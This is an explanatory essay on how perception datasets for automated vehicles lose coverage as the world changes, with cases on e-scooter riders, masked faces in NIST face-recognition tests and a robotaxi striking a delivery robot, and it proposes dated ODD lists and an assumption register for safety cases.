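# How training and test datasets lose coverage as the world changes, and what must be done about it

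## What a dataset is judged to cover, and how a changing world undoes the judgement

A perception system is the part of an automated machine that turns sensor data, usually camera images, into a description of its surroundings, such as the positions of cars, people and lane edges. In present-day vehicles, neural networks do most of this work. To train a network to detect pedestrians, engineers collect images, have people mark every pedestrian in them, and adjust the network until its output matches the marks, rather than writing rules for what a pedestrian looks like. They then measure the network's errors on marked images that they held back. The images and marks make up the dataset, which stays the same after it is collected, while people start using new vehicles and wearing new clothes, and cities repaint their roads.

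### A detector from before the scooters

Suppose a carmaker gathers street images in 2016 and 2017, labels the pedestrians, cyclists and cars in them, and trains a detector for an automatic emergency brake. The safety team checks that the images include old people and children, rain, dusk, and figures half hidden behind parked vans. The test results are good, the reviewers accept that the data represents city streets, and the car goes on sale. In 2018 companies start to put shared electric scooters on the pavements of large cities. Soon the car meets people every day who stand upright like pedestrians but cross its path at the speed of a bicycle. Nothing in the car has broken, and a closer look at the streets of 2017 would not have exposed a mistake by the safety team.

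The carmaker is invented, but the detector's error is real. Apurv, Tian and Sherony (2021), in *Detection of E-scooter Riders in Naturalistic Scenes*, ran YOLOv3, a popular object detector trained on the public image collection COCO, on street scenes with scooter riders in them. It found 140 of 171 riders and labelled them "person". It also missed more than a third of the ordinary pedestrians in the same images, so the missed riders are weak evidence that it detects scooter riders less reliably than pedestrians. The problem is the "person" label on the riders it did find, because riders can reach 45 km/h, faster than any pedestrian, according to Gilroy, Mullins and colleagues (2022) in *E-Scooter Rider Detection and Classification in Dense Urban Environments*. Rasch and Pai (2026), in *MicroVision*, report that existing public datasets still tend to group riders with pedestrians under "person"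 or contain no e-scooters at all.

### What the reviewers accepted

The *operational design domain* (ODD) is the set of conditions for which engineers design a system, such as road types, weather and the road users present. The car industry mostly takes its definition from SAE J3016, which also includes limits on geography and time of day, and the required presence or absence of certain traffic. Engineers derive requirements, test scenarios and risk analyses from the ODD, as *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (2026) describes. To write the ODD, they can use ISO 34503, a standard taxonomy that arranges terms from general to specific.

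*Coverage* is the share of what a system encounters in its ODD, weighted by frequency, that its data represents well enough for training and testing. A *coverage claim* is the statement that the dataset represents the ODD adequately, with the reasons and assumptions behind it. It is part of a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Certification* is the decision, by an authority or by the maker alone, to allow the system's release. *Coverage loss* is the fall in coverage caused by the world changing while the dataset stays the same.

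Carmakers rarely publish safety cases, but Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, released a complete one for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency brake that runs only in a simulator. Its ODD is deliberately narrow: a rural single-lane road in clear daylight, a car travelling at up to 70 km/h, and no other object but one pedestrian, who stands still or moves steadily at less than 15 km/h. The coverage claim depends mostly on two data requirements. The images must include every type of pedestrian in the ODD and every pace from standing still to running at 15 km/h. The team met these requirements with eight human figures from the simulator's catalogue (six adults in three styles of dress, a child and a construction worker), moving at four speeds through 4,928 scenarios.

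Such a claim can almost be checked in a simulator, because the catalogue lists everyone who can ever appear. A street has no such list, so the claim there rests on assumptions about who uses the road. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021), the University of York method that Borg and colleagues followed, requires developers to state these assumptions in their data requirements. One example is "People on foot move at up to 15 km/h". That assumption was reasonable and still holds, but it came with an unwritten one that is no longer true, that anyone who looks like a person on foot is one.

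Speed alone puts a scooter rider at 20 km/h outside SMIRK's ODD, so the dataset has arguably lost no coverage, since nobody promised it would cover such a rider. If the maker instead defines the ODD by place (urban streets, with whoever uses them), the rider is inside it and coverage has fallen. Defining it by place is more useful for a car on public roads, because the car meets the rider under either definition and the driver cannot choose streets without scooters.

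### Why a good test result expires

Engineers measure a detector's error rate on held-back images and expect about the same rate on the road. Statistical learning theory justifies that expectation only if the training data, the test data and the data the system later faces are all independent samples from the same probability distribution (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020, *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning*). Developers typically try to meet this condition by collecting plenty of data and splitting it at random (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025, *Adaptive Neural Networks for Intelligent Data-Driven Development*). A random split ensures that the training and test images resemble each other, but not that either resembles what the detector will see on the road next year.

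A little algebra shows the size of the problem. Let $R_P$ be the detector's error rate on the mix of things present when the team collected its data; the test set estimates this number. Suppose that later a fraction $\pi$ of all encounters is of some new sort, on which the error rate is $R_N$. If the rest of the traffic is unchanged, the error rate on the road becomes

$$R_{\text{road}} = (1-\pi)\,R_P + \pi\,R_N .$$

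To use invented figures, if the error rate is 2% on the old mix and 30% on scooter riders, and riders make up 5% of encounters, the error rate on the road is 3.4%. The team will still get 2% whenever it reruns its old test set, because those images contain no scooters. Adding more images from the same period would only make the 2% estimate more precise.

The formula treats all errors as equally serious, but safety engineers do not. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) describes risk as exposure multiplied by severity, so a rare event with grave consequences can matter as much as a common one with mild consequences. Coverage reflects exposure but not severity, so a system may keep 99% coverage and still have most of its added danger in the missing 1%.

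The field already knows this. But *2COOOL* (2025), the paper of a workshop on road hazards that no label covers, reports that most autonomous vehicles still operate under a "closed-world assumption" that inputs on the road will resemble the training data.

### Four kinds of change

When the distribution changes, engineers need to know what kind of change occurred, because that determines what they can salvage from the old labels. Let $x$ be an image and $y$ its correct label. The dataset samples a joint distribution $P(x,y) = P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, where $P(y)$ describes how often each kind of thing appears and $P(x \mid y)$ describes what it looks like. As the world changes, a new value of $y$ can appear, a known $y can start to look different, a known $y$ can become more or less common, or the correct $y$ for the same $x$ can change.

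The scooter rider is a *new category*, a kind of object or rule that did not exist, or that nobody labelled, when the data was collected. The boxes around real pedestrians are still correct, but the dataset needs a new label, and any early scooter riders marked "person" need to be rechecked. Adding recent images under the old labels would make things worse, because it would train the network to merge two groups that the car should distinguish. Someone also has to decide who counts as a scooter rider. Rasch and Pai label a person on a scooter as an e-scooterist, even when waiting at a red light, but label a person pushing one as a pedestrian plus a vehicle.

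In a *changed appearance*, a familiar kind of object looks or moves differently than before. Willers and colleagues give the example of new vehicles coming onto the market. Another example is a person wearing a face mask. The existing labels and the list of possible labels remain valid, and the dataset only lacks pictures of the new appearance.

A *changed frequency* leaves even the pictures valid. If a city builds cycle lanes and bicycles go from a twentieth of the traffic to a fifth, the dataset's pictures of cyclists are still usable and correctly labelled, but they make up too small a share of it. This is often the mildest case, because engineers can reweight the data they have. The exception is a kind of road user that was so rare at first that the team left it out. Rasch and Pai excluded large delivery cargo cycles from their Gothenburg images of 2024 and 2025 because they were so rare.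 If these cycles became common, they would be a new category for a detector trained on those images.

The last kind, a *changed meaning or rule*, can make old labels false. For example, cars may have used a kerbside strip until the city repainted it as a cycle lane. An old image of the strip labelled "drivable" still correctly describes the old paint, but if the dataset ties the label to a location, as a map does, the label is now wrong. Labels also become wrong when the law changes the meaning of a marking that looks the same, because every example that was correct under the old law now trains the network to do what is forbidden. A newly introduced sign is easier to handle because the network lacks examples of it but has no old labels that contradict it.

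Two papers use the term "semantic shift" for different changes that need different repairs. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) use it for known objects with unfamiliar attributes, and call unknown categories "novelty". Shoeb and colleagues use "semantic shift" for unknown categories, such as electric scooters. Ferreira and colleagues also define distributional shift so that the process generating the labels stays fixed, so their scheme does not cover the repainted lane.

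### Neighbouring problems with other causes

A dataset can fail to match the road even if nothing has changed since it was collected. Abrecht and colleagues note that any finite sample of an open world leaves a gap, especially among rare things. Wheelchair users, for instance, are fewer than walking pedestrians and so appear less often in the data. Such a gap exists on the day of certification, and a better collection effort could have narrowed it. Coverage loss happens when the world changes after collection, so it would affect even a perfect dataset. If a pedestrian detector is trained only on summer data, the lack of winter coats is a gap from the start, because winter was foreseeable and the team could have recorded for a full year, as Rasch and Pai did.

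Coverage loss, as the term is used here, excludes sensor ageing, though this boundary is harder to draw. Abrecht and colleagues class sensor ageing as shift over time, along with fashion and new technology, which makes sense if one considers only the network's input, since that drifts in each case. But they also distinguish the distribution of things in the ODD (road users, weather, road features) from the distribution of sensor data (pixels), and a clouding lens changes the pixels but not the street. A technician can replace the camera, and Ferreira and colleagues list backup sensors and noise removal among the answers to such faults. None of these measures helps when the objects themselves look different.

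A system moved to another city encounters different streets even though no time has passed. Abrecht and colleagues call this *domain mismatch* and treat it separately from change over time, although they concede that some tools, such as drift detection, work for both. They separate the two because an operator can decide whether to enter a new region and collect data there first, but a carmaker can't decide when scooters arrive.

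### From the scooter to the collision

An outdated dataset leads to harm only through a chain of events. The standard ISO 21448 describes such a chain for *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), which means safety from hazards that arise when nothing is broken but the function is not good enough. Abrecht and colleagues apply the chain to neural networks. An underlying source, which they call a safety concern, leaves the network with a *functional insufficiency*. A *triggering condition* in the world activates it and causes an *output insufficiency*, a wrong or missing output, which may lead to *hazardous behaviour* of the vehicle.

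For the invented carmaker, the source is the change in the streets after 2017. The insufficiency is that the network has no class for scooter riders and assigns them to the nearest one it has. It lies dormant until a rider comes out from behind a parked van at 20 km/h, eight metres from the car's path, and the network labels the rider "pedestrian". Suppose the planning software assumes that anything with that label moves at a walking pace of 5 km/h. It calculates that the rider will reach the car's path in just under six seconds, but the rider gets there in about one and a half, so the car brakes late.

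A wrong label does not always create a hazard. If a rider has stopped in the middle of the lane, a vehicle that labels the rider "pedestrian" should still brake. Abrecht and colleagues give the example of an unfamiliar sign that requires vehicles to stop. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also requires stopping, no hazard follows. The effect of a wrong label also depends on the design of the rest of the vehicle. SMIRK takes speed from its radar and calculates the time to collision before it consults the camera, so it would brake as fully for a fast rider labelled "pedestrian" as for a walker.

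SMIRK also contains an *out-of-distribution detector*, software that flags inputs unlike the training data, to keep the car from braking for objects that are not people. If it flagged the scooter rider, it could veto a braking command that was correct even though the rider had been mislabelled. Borg and colleagues used simple solids such as cones and cubes as their unfamiliar objects, so how SMIRK would treat a rider is unknown. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that unfamiliar data can be safe and familiar data dangerous, and they would judge such monitors by whether they catch wrong predictions. Gilroy and colleagues warn that confusing riders with pedestrians can also cause needless emergency braking, which could lead to a collision from behind.

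### How the problem got its name

In 2020, Willers and colleagues at the supplier Bosch listed nine safety concerns, the second of which was "distributional shift over time". They argue that because engineers train and test a network at one point in time and the world keeps changing, even a perfect algorithm will eventually face inputs from a different distribution. Any countermeasure therefore has to work for the whole life of the product.

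They proposed two measures. One is to make networks report reliably how confident they are. This looks weak against scooters, because results cited in their own paper show that common networks can be arbitrarily confident even about inputs far from the training data, and a scooter rider is not far from it. The other is continuous learning and updating, mostly outside the vehicle. The car or some other mechanism picks out useful new data and sends it to a data centre, where engineers train and validate a new version. The maker then installs it over the air or in a workshop.

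Abrecht and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier paper, circulated a revision in 2023 and published it in 2024. They expanded the nine concerns to fourteen. Shift over time kept its name, but its causes now included seasons, worn sensors and cultural change. They split the first concern of 2020, that the data might be a poor approximation of the real world, into four: the ODD is hard to specify in detail, the sample covers it incompletely, the data carries biases, and the data may come from a different domain. A team that finds its detector failing on scooter riders can now ask whether it overlooked them, recorded its data in the wrong place, or collected the data before the world changed.

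The revision also grouped the concerns by origin. It placed shift over time under "open-world context", a group that applies to any component of an automated vehicle, whether or not it contains a neural network. This changes the emphasis, since a hand-written rule about how fast people cross the road goes out of date just as a trained one does. Both lists are the considered opinions of engineers, refined in discussion with other experts, and neither paper measures how quickly a driving dataset ages. The later paper also omits the catalogue of countermeasures, on the grounds that these depend on the system and task, while the concerns carry over between projects.

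## What happened when masks, e-scooters, delivery robots and new road layouts appeared

Face recognition provides the clearest measurements of how older systems perform after the world changes, because a government laboratory was already running a large test when people began to wear masks in 2020. Researchers who wanted to test how well existing systems detect e-scooters had to collect pictures first, and by then the scooters had been on the streets for years. For delivery robots, the evidence is a single collision. Engineers who warn about new car shapes and road signs have based their arguments on examples.

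### Face masks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lets developers submit face recognition algorithms at any time and scores them all on the same photographs. When the pandemic began, it therefore already had algorithms whose developers had not expected a test on masks, along with their scores on bare faces. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, July 2020) tested 89 of these algorithms on masked faces.

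Each algorithm had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person. One was an unmasked portrait from an application for an immigration benefit. The other was a webcam picture from a US border crossing. The team's software drew a mask on the webcam picture by locating landmarks on the face and painting a solid shape over the lower part, according to conference slides from NIST (2020). The test used 6.2 million images of a million people.

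An algorithm of this kind gives each pair of photographs a similarity score $s$ and accepts the pair if the score reaches a threshold $t$. It can go wrong in two ways:

$$\text{FNMR}(t) = P(s < t \mid \text{same person}), \qquad \text{FMR}(t) = P(s \ge t \mid \text{different people}).$$

The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of rightful travellers the system turns away, and the false match rate (FMR) is the share of impostors it accepts. A higher threshold turns away more of both groups, so an FNMR means little without the FMR at the same threshold. The headline figures are for thresholds that produce at most one false match in 100,000 impostor attempts.

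At that setting, the most accurate algorithms failed on about 0.3% of travellers without masks and about 5% of those with the mask that covered the most, about 70% of the face. Some other algorithms that had failed on fewer than 1% of bare faces now failed on 20% to 50% of masked ones. NIST's announcement combined the two groups, reporting errors of 5% to 50% for "even the best" algorithms, though the most accurate ones failed only about 5% of the time.

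Two algorithms whose error rates were less than a percentage point apart in 2019 might have differed far more on masked faces a year later, with one failing ten times as often as the other. Their scores on bare faces did not predict this gap, and rerunning the old test in July 2020 would still have given an error rate of 0.3% for the best algorithms. If half of all travellers wear the largest mask, that rate rises to $0.5 \times 0.3\% + 0.5 \times 5\% = 2.65\%$, about nine times as high.

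The loss also depended on the kind of mask. For the median algorithm, Ngan and colleagues found that the failure rate rose by a factor of about 10 when the mask left the nose free, 25 when it covered the nose in the usual way, and 36 when it reached almost to the eyes. Wide masks caused about twice as many failures as round ones. Black masks were worse than light-blue ones for most algorithms, though the team did not know why. A developer who collects only pictures of people in blue surgical masks may therefore not fix the problem for masked faces in general.

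Masks caused the algorithms to reject more genuine travellers, but false matches, in which an algorithm accepts a stranger, became slightly rarer, by less than a factor of two in most cases. A rejected traveller can usually try again with a straighter pose or better light, but Ngan and colleagues warn that a second attempt may not help if the algorithm fails systematically on masks.

Some people wore masks before 2020, in hospitals, laboratories and heavily polluted places, so a small part of the coverage gap existed from the start. The pandemic made masks common within months, changing how often they appeared as well as how people looked.

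### How far the mask problem was repaired

By November 2020 developers had sent NIST 65 newer algorithms. *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) found that some developers had cut their algorithms' failure rates on masked faces by up to a factor of ten. But the median failure rate fell by only about 25%, and some of the new algorithms still failed on 10% to 40% of masked images despite doing well on unmasked faces.

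The most accurate algorithms hardly improved. With the largest mask, the best failure rate was about 5% in both reports, and a few algorithms from before the pandemic were still among the most accurate. The tenfold gains therefore seem to reflect weaker algorithms catching up more than a general advance. In the best cases, the November algorithms failed on 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, which Ngan and colleagues considered comparable to the best results on bare faces in mid-2017. By that measure, after eight months of work, accuracy on masked faces was still about three years behind accuracy on bare faces.

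It is hard to tell what the successful developers did, because NIST treats each algorithm as a black box and did not know whether its developers had designed it for masks. The test therefore cannot separate the effect of new training pictures from that of a new design. Ngan and colleagues sketch one possible design, in which the software first checks both photographs for a mask. If it finds one in either, it compares only the region around the eyes. Otherwise it compares the whole face. Adding training pictures with the old labels would not be enough to build this.

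Comparing two masked photographs can make face recognition less secure. An airport might, for example, photograph passengers in their masks at check-in and compare them with that picture at the gate. With masks in both photographs, many algorithms in the tests rejected fewer rightful travellers, but most also accepted 10 to 100 times as many impostors at the same threshold. A false match rate of one in 100,000 would rise to between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. A plausible reason is that two masked strangers resemble each other more than two unmasked ones do. Algorithms from two developers, Idemia and Pensees, had roughly constant false match rates whichever photographs showed masks.

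These results are now old. NIST kept the test open, but its *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* page, last updated in March 2025, still points to the November 2020 report. A vendor's summary, Neurotechnology's *FRTE Face Masks Effects*, gives later figures from NIST's running results as of 20 December 2023. After 263 submissions, with only one false match allowed per million, the best algorithm on masked faces failed on 0.60% of them, and the best on bare faces failed on 0.13%. Neurotechnology has an interest in advertising the test, where it came third with 0.75%, but a competitor achieved the best result.

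The best masked result of 2023 was far better than any in the 2020 reports, even though the setting was ten times as strict. But the best failure rate was still between four and five times as high with masks as without. Part of that gap may be permanent, because no amount of training data can recover the information a mask hides.

Drawn masks also imitate real ones imperfectly. The software fits each drawn mask to the face, whereas mass-produced masks fit some people badly. Drawn masks also have one flat colour and don't affect the camera's exposure, while a real black mask may make the camera overexpose the eyes. The US Department of Homeland Security tested real masks in the autumn of 2020, in a hall that roughly simulated an airport. According to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition up to 96 percent accurate with masks*, 582 volunteers from 60 countries walked up to six camera systems,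 whose pictures went to 13 matching systems. Biometric Update's *DHS finds masks cause jump in face biometrics errors for some races* reports that the median system identified 93% of people without masks and 77% with them, and that the best system identified 96% with masks.

The department repeated the exercise in 2021 with a particular focus on masks. Three quarters of all errors occurred while the system was taking the photograph and the rest during matching, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. This count is not limited to masked volunteers, but it suggests that a test that starts from finished photographs, as NIST's does, can miss a large share of errors.

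These percentages don't apply to cars, because a border camera photographs a cooperative person at close range and its software has to distinguish that person from everyone else. A pedestrian detector only has to detect that somebody is there, and a mask covers a tiny part of a body seen from thirty metres. The test method can still be used for pedestrian detectors. It runs the same algorithms on the same pictures with one thing changed, and counts the errors.

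### E-scooters

As far as the published work on scooter detection shows, nobody ran such a controlled test when scooter-sharing companies grew quickly in 2018. Injury figures give a rough idea of how fast scooter use grew. Apurv and colleagues cite a 365% rise in scooter-related hospital admissions in North America around that time. Gilroy and colleagues cite a rate of 115 injuries per million scooter trips, against 15 for bicycles and 2 for walking, and a forecast that shared scooters might account for 8% to 15% of all trips shorter than five miles. None of these figures directly measures how often cars encounter scooters, which coverage depends on. They suggest riders are unusually exposed to harm, although many may have been hurt in falls with no car nearby.

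Apurv and colleagues left YOLOv3 unchanged and added a second network, MobileNetV2, to pick out scooter riders from everyone YOLOv3 labels "person". The software triples the width of each box that YOLOv3 draws around a person and extends it downwards by a quarter of its height, so that a scooter under the person's feet falls inside. MobileNetV2 then classifies the person in the larger crop as riding or not riding. The team trained it on about 19,000 crops, half of them showing scooter riders.

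On street images from a separate day of recording, the second network recognised 127 of the 140 riders whom YOLOv3 had found, which cut the share of all 171 riders whom the system called pedestrians from 82% to about 8%. It also classified 616 of 622 other people correctly. But it could not recover the 31 riders whom YOLOv3 had missed, because it never receives crops of them, and the full system recognised only 74% of riders. The 171 riders came from only 12 encounters with the recording car, and successive pictures of the same rider look much alike, so the sample is less informative than its size suggests.

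The fix by Apurv and colleagues worked poorly on harder images. Gilroy and colleagues assembled 1,130 images from the web and other public collections, 543 with scooter riders and 587 with pedestrians or cyclists. The share of the person hidden by objects ranged from 0 to 99%. Apurv and colleagues had reported an accuracy above 0.9 for their second network, but their full method scored 0.439 on the new images.

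Gilroy and colleagues then built a better version, which scored 0.599 after training on the same scooter pictures. A larger second network raised the score only to 0.460. The rest of the gain came from a different person detector and a new rule for enlarging the boxes. If a box is less than two and a half times as tall as it is wide, something is probably hiding the person's legs, so the software extends the box further down to where the scooter should be. A team that had responded to the low score by collecting more pictures of fully visible riders would have missed this problem with the boxes.

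These scores are better for ranking methods than for estimating how many riders a car would miss. Accuracy here also counts correct answers about people who are not on scooters, so software that never reported a rider would score about 0.52 if the formula is read literally. Not all of the drop comes from lost coverage. Gilroy and colleagues note that detectors of pedestrians and cyclists also struggle with half-hidden people, and that weakness existed before e-scooters appeared.

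Researchers disagree about when a detector should combine several video frames to find scooters. Sabri, Djilali and colleagues (2024), in *Detection of Micromobility Vehicles in Urban Traffic Videos*, combine frames because scooters are small and thin, and a single frame may blur or hide them. They report substantially better detection than existing methods. Gilroy and colleagues accept that several frames give more reliable results but would use them only for distant riders, because the technique takes time. A rider at 20 km/h covers nearly three metres in half a second. For a rider who appears from behind a parked van, Gilroy and colleagues want a detector that succeeds on a single frame.

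The first retraining of a detector for e-scooters came in 2018, the year of the scooter boom, but it served only one narrow job. According to Gilroy and colleagues, the city of Santa Monica worked with researchers at California Polytechnic State University to retrain an existing detector to count scooters on pavements. Shared data took longer to appear. Apurv and colleagues knew of no earlier benchmark when they presented theirs in 2021, and most of the scooter datasets that followed came from North America.

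Rasch and Pai started recording a year-round dataset in Gothenburg in July 2024 and published it twenty months later, in March 2026. It contains 5,091 scooter riders and 4,772 cyclists. The best of three current detectors reached a mean average precision of 0.726 on test scenes left out of its training data. This measure combines how many objects a detector finds, how many false alarms it raises and how tightly its boxes fit, so 0.726 does not mean that it found 73% of the riders. The result shows that a current detector can learn the category. It does not show how much accuracy an outdated detector loses, because Rasch and Pai trained all three on the new pictures and did not report how an older one performs on them.

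Once somebody has defined scooter riders as a category, people label them consistently. Three annotators labelled the same 258 images, and Rasch and Pai measured their agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.94 for scooter riders but only 0.73 for scooters without a rider. These parked or fallen scooters are also a new kind of obstacle on the pavement. A carmaker could not use the dataset as it is, because the pictures were taken on pavements and cycle paths, with the camera on a handlebar or in a walker's hand.

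*Dynamic Risk Generation for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that only a limited number of recent traffic datasets still include e-scooters. Most of these are for detecting riders or predicting their intentions, and few help test how a vehicle reacts to them. The paper proposes rebuilding real encounters in a simulator and varying the rider's movements. It also cites a finding that about 40% of scooter injuries happen at night, so daytime images alone would miss much of the danger.

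All of this concerns public data. Carmakers and robotaxi companies collect their own, and some may have added scooters years earlier. Open research took eight years to catch up, from 2018 to 2026, but that is a poor guide to how long any particular vehicle on the road lacked a scooter category.

### A robotaxi and a delivery robot

On the night of 27 December 2024, a driverless Waymo taxi hit a Serve Robotics pavement delivery robot in West Hollywood. In a video described by TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024), the robot crossed the street, reached the kerb, backed up a little and set off towards the ramp, and the taxi hit it while turning right. Waymo said its car had braked hard and was moving at 4 miles per hour (about 6 km/h) when it hit the robot. The taxi had no passenger, and neither machine was damaged.

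Waymo also said that its system had correctly recognised the robot as an inanimate object. That label is accurate, as "person" is for a scooter rider, but in both cases the danger is that the rest of the software may use the label to predict the wrong movement. Most inanimate objects at a kerb, such as bins and boxes, stay still, but this robot paused and then drove into the turning lane. If the taxi's software predicted that the robot would stay still, the collision is an example of coverage loss, because the data behind that prediction came from streets with few such robots.

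But the public account fits other explanations equally well. The software may have predicted the movement but had too little time to stop. It may also have been designed to accept a smaller safety margin, since Waymo told TechCrunch that its cars are more cautious around children and pedestrians. New training data would not change such a design choice. Serve said that a remote supervisor was controlling the robot, so a person may have chosen the awkward manoeuvre.

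Waymo could tell these explanations apart by checking where its software predicted the robot would go, or by replaying the scene in simulation with a pedestrian in the robot's place. TechCrunch had neither kind of evidence, and it reported no change to either company's data or software. The car detected the robot in time to brake, which is evidence against the explanation that it couldn't see the robot. Serve called this the first collision between one of its robots and a robotaxi, but estimating how often such encounters go wrong would also require knowing how many passed without incident.

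The AI Incident Database lists *Waymo Robotaxi Allegedly Collides With Serve Robotics Delivery Bot in Los Angeles* under "lack of capability or robustness". The entry adds no independent evidence, because software assigned the category and the only report listed is TechCrunch's.

### New vehicle shapes, signs and road layouts

Willers and colleagues gave new car models as an example of a changing world, and Abrecht and colleagues gave an unfamiliar sign requiring drivers to stop. Neither team tested a detector on its example. Abrecht and colleagues say that a network may well correctly classify something that was not in its training data, but that the danger grows as it encounters more such things.

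A car with an unusual shape is like a masked face in that the old label is still right but the network may not recognise the object. The mask results suggest that two detectors with equal scores on current cars may not do equally well on future ones. New car models join the traffic gradually, so makers of perception systems should have more time to adapt than face recognition developers had in the spring of 2020.

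Unlike the errors caused by scooters, those caused by an altered road stay in one place. Suppose a car relies on a stored map and a city has rebuilt 1% of the junctions on it. The map is still 99% correct, but a commuter who uses one of the rebuilt junctions meets the error on every trip. An average over the whole city would hide this almost completely. The repair is simple once somebody knows where the error is, because a new survey of that junction corrects the map. A survey of one street would not have trained a detector to recognise scooters.

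NIST's method could also be used for a new road sign. Engineers could take recorded street scenes, replace the old sign with the new design, and compare the detector's errors on the two versions. Like the drawn masks, the pasted signs would differ from real ones, because they would not reflect headlights or fade in the sun. But engineers would have an estimate of the change in errors before the first real sign went up, and no one had such an estimate for masks or scooters before they appeared.

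| Case | Kind of change | Speed of spread | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face masks | Changed appearance that also became far more frequent | Months, in 2020 | Strong for matching faces: 89 older algorithms on the same photographs with and without masks, and a separate test with real masks. The percentages do not apply to driving. |
| E-scooters | New category | A few years from 2018 | Moderate for confusion with pedestrians, weak for missed riders: one older detector, 171 riders from 12 encounters. |
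| Delivery robots | New category | Unknown | Weak: one collision at 4 mph, known mainly from a video and the companies' statements. |
| New vehicle shapes | Changed appearance | Probably gradual, as new models join the traffic | An example from Willers and colleagues, without measurements. |
| New signs and road layouts | New category, or changed meaning where old labels become false | Sudden at each site | A hypothetical stop sign from Abrecht and colleagues, without measurements. |

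## Writing down at certification what the dataset assumes about the world

Three years after certification, a reviewer can tell whether a safety case's coverage claim still holds only if someone wrote down what would make it false. "The dataset represents urban traffic adequately" is too vague to check. A more useful claim gives dates and places, as in this invented example: "On the streets of Hamburg, Lyon and Turin between March 2016 and October 2017, more than 99% of people on the carriageway were walking, cycling or riding a motorcycle, and the dataset contains at least 2,000 examples of each." Anyone can count again on the same streets to find out whether the share is still above 99%.

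Many dataset requirements concern only the dataset itself, so a dataset that meets them will still meet them however much the roads change. For example, *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) includes requirements that a test set have at least 2,200 frames and that the data for training and validation include at least 10,000 fully annotated images.

Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, includes a requirement that refers to the world. In his example, a detector for British traffic signs, every sign in the images must be one found on UK roads, as defined by regulations of 2016. Because the requirement gives the year, a later reader can compare those regulations with the current ones. But if the government introduced a new sign in 2028, the dataset would still pass, because all its images would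 still show signs from the 2016 regulations. The requirement depends on an unwritten assumption that those regulations describe the signs currently on the road, and the new sign would make that assumption false. A second requirement, for equal numbers of every sign in the 2016 regulations, would expose a missing old sign but not a missing new one.

### How an unchanged description takes in new road users

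Suppose the carmaker with the 2017 dataset defined its ODD as "urban streets with vulnerable road users". "Vulnerable road users" is a common term for people who travel without a vehicle body around them, which in 2017 meant pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and wheelchair users. Two years later it also covered scooter riders. Nobody had edited the document, so nobody had a reason to review it.

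Let $F(t)$ be the kinds of road user that fit the description at time $t$, and let $L$ be the kinds in the dataset, which stays fixed after collection at time $t_0$. The reviewers accepted that $F(t_0) \subseteq L$. The car now drives among the kinds in $F(t)$, and its dataset lacks those in $F(t) \setminus L$.

The carmaker could instead have listed the categories "pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists and wheelchair users". Such a list is easy to compare with the dataset's labels, but it leaves out scooter riders, which puts them outside the ODD on paper, just as SMIRK's speed limit does. The functional description includes them, but a reader can't tell from it that the data lacks them.

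Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues (2023), in *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products*, analyse a similar problem in aviation. They describe an ODD by parameters with permitted ranges. They call a data point a "novelty" if it lies within all the ranges but would have been outside the ODD had the engineers included one more parameter. Ferreira and colleagues use the word differently. If a carmaker describes people only by height and position, a scooter rider is a novelty, and speed is the missing parameter.

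Kaakai and colleagues also distinguish the ODD that engineers specify from the ODD the system meets in operation. In their example, engineers specify a take-off function for speeds up to Mach 0.4, but heavy cargo aircraft often take off faster. The engineers must either exclude cargo aircraft or raise the limit to, say, Mach 0.5. A carmaker has fewer options because it can't keep scooters off the street.

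Experts usually write the ODD early in development, and it often turns out to be incomplete, as Christensen, Köster and colleagues (2026), in *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data*, point out. They propose deriving it from recorded data instead. Each recorded condition $x_i$ becomes the centre of a bell-shaped function $\alpha_i(x)$, which equals 1 at the recorded point and falls towards 0 with distance. The functions combine into one score,

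$$\alpha(x) = 1 - \prod_i \bigl(1 - \alpha_i(x)\bigr),$$

and a condition $x$ belongs to the ODD if its score reaches a threshold. To use invented numbers, a pedestrian recorded at 5 km/h, with a bell 3 km/h wide, contributes $e^{-\frac{1}{2}(15/3)^2} \approx 0.000004$ to the score of an upright figure at 20 km/h. The scooter rider would be outside the ODD, provided somebody had chosen speed as a parameter.

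Engineers can update an ODD of this kind as new data arrives. But an ODD derived from the training data alone is a poor basis for a coverage claim, because the dataset covers it almost by construction and the claim could hardly ever become false.

A carmaker can avoid these problems by writing down a functional description and a dated list. The description, for example "anyone on the carriageway who is not inside a vehicle", determines what the car has to handle. The list, for example "as of October 2017: pedestrians, cyclists, motorcyclists, wheelchair users", records what the data contains. A road user who fits the description but is missing from the list shows that coverage has fallen.

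### A register of assumptions

A dated list leaves out many of the safety team's assumptions, such as how fast pedestrians move. The team can record these in a register, a table in the safety case with one entry for each assumption behind the coverage claim. Each entry gives the assumption, when and where its evidence was collected, an indicator to watch, the value that triggers a review, an owner and an action.

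The indicators come from existing safety engineering practice. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) describes how engineers use them to compare the "world as imagined" during design with the "world as observed" in operation. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products, requires such indicators. *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements* (2026) cites advice to assign an indicator to each claim in the safety case to test whether the claim's assumptions hold.

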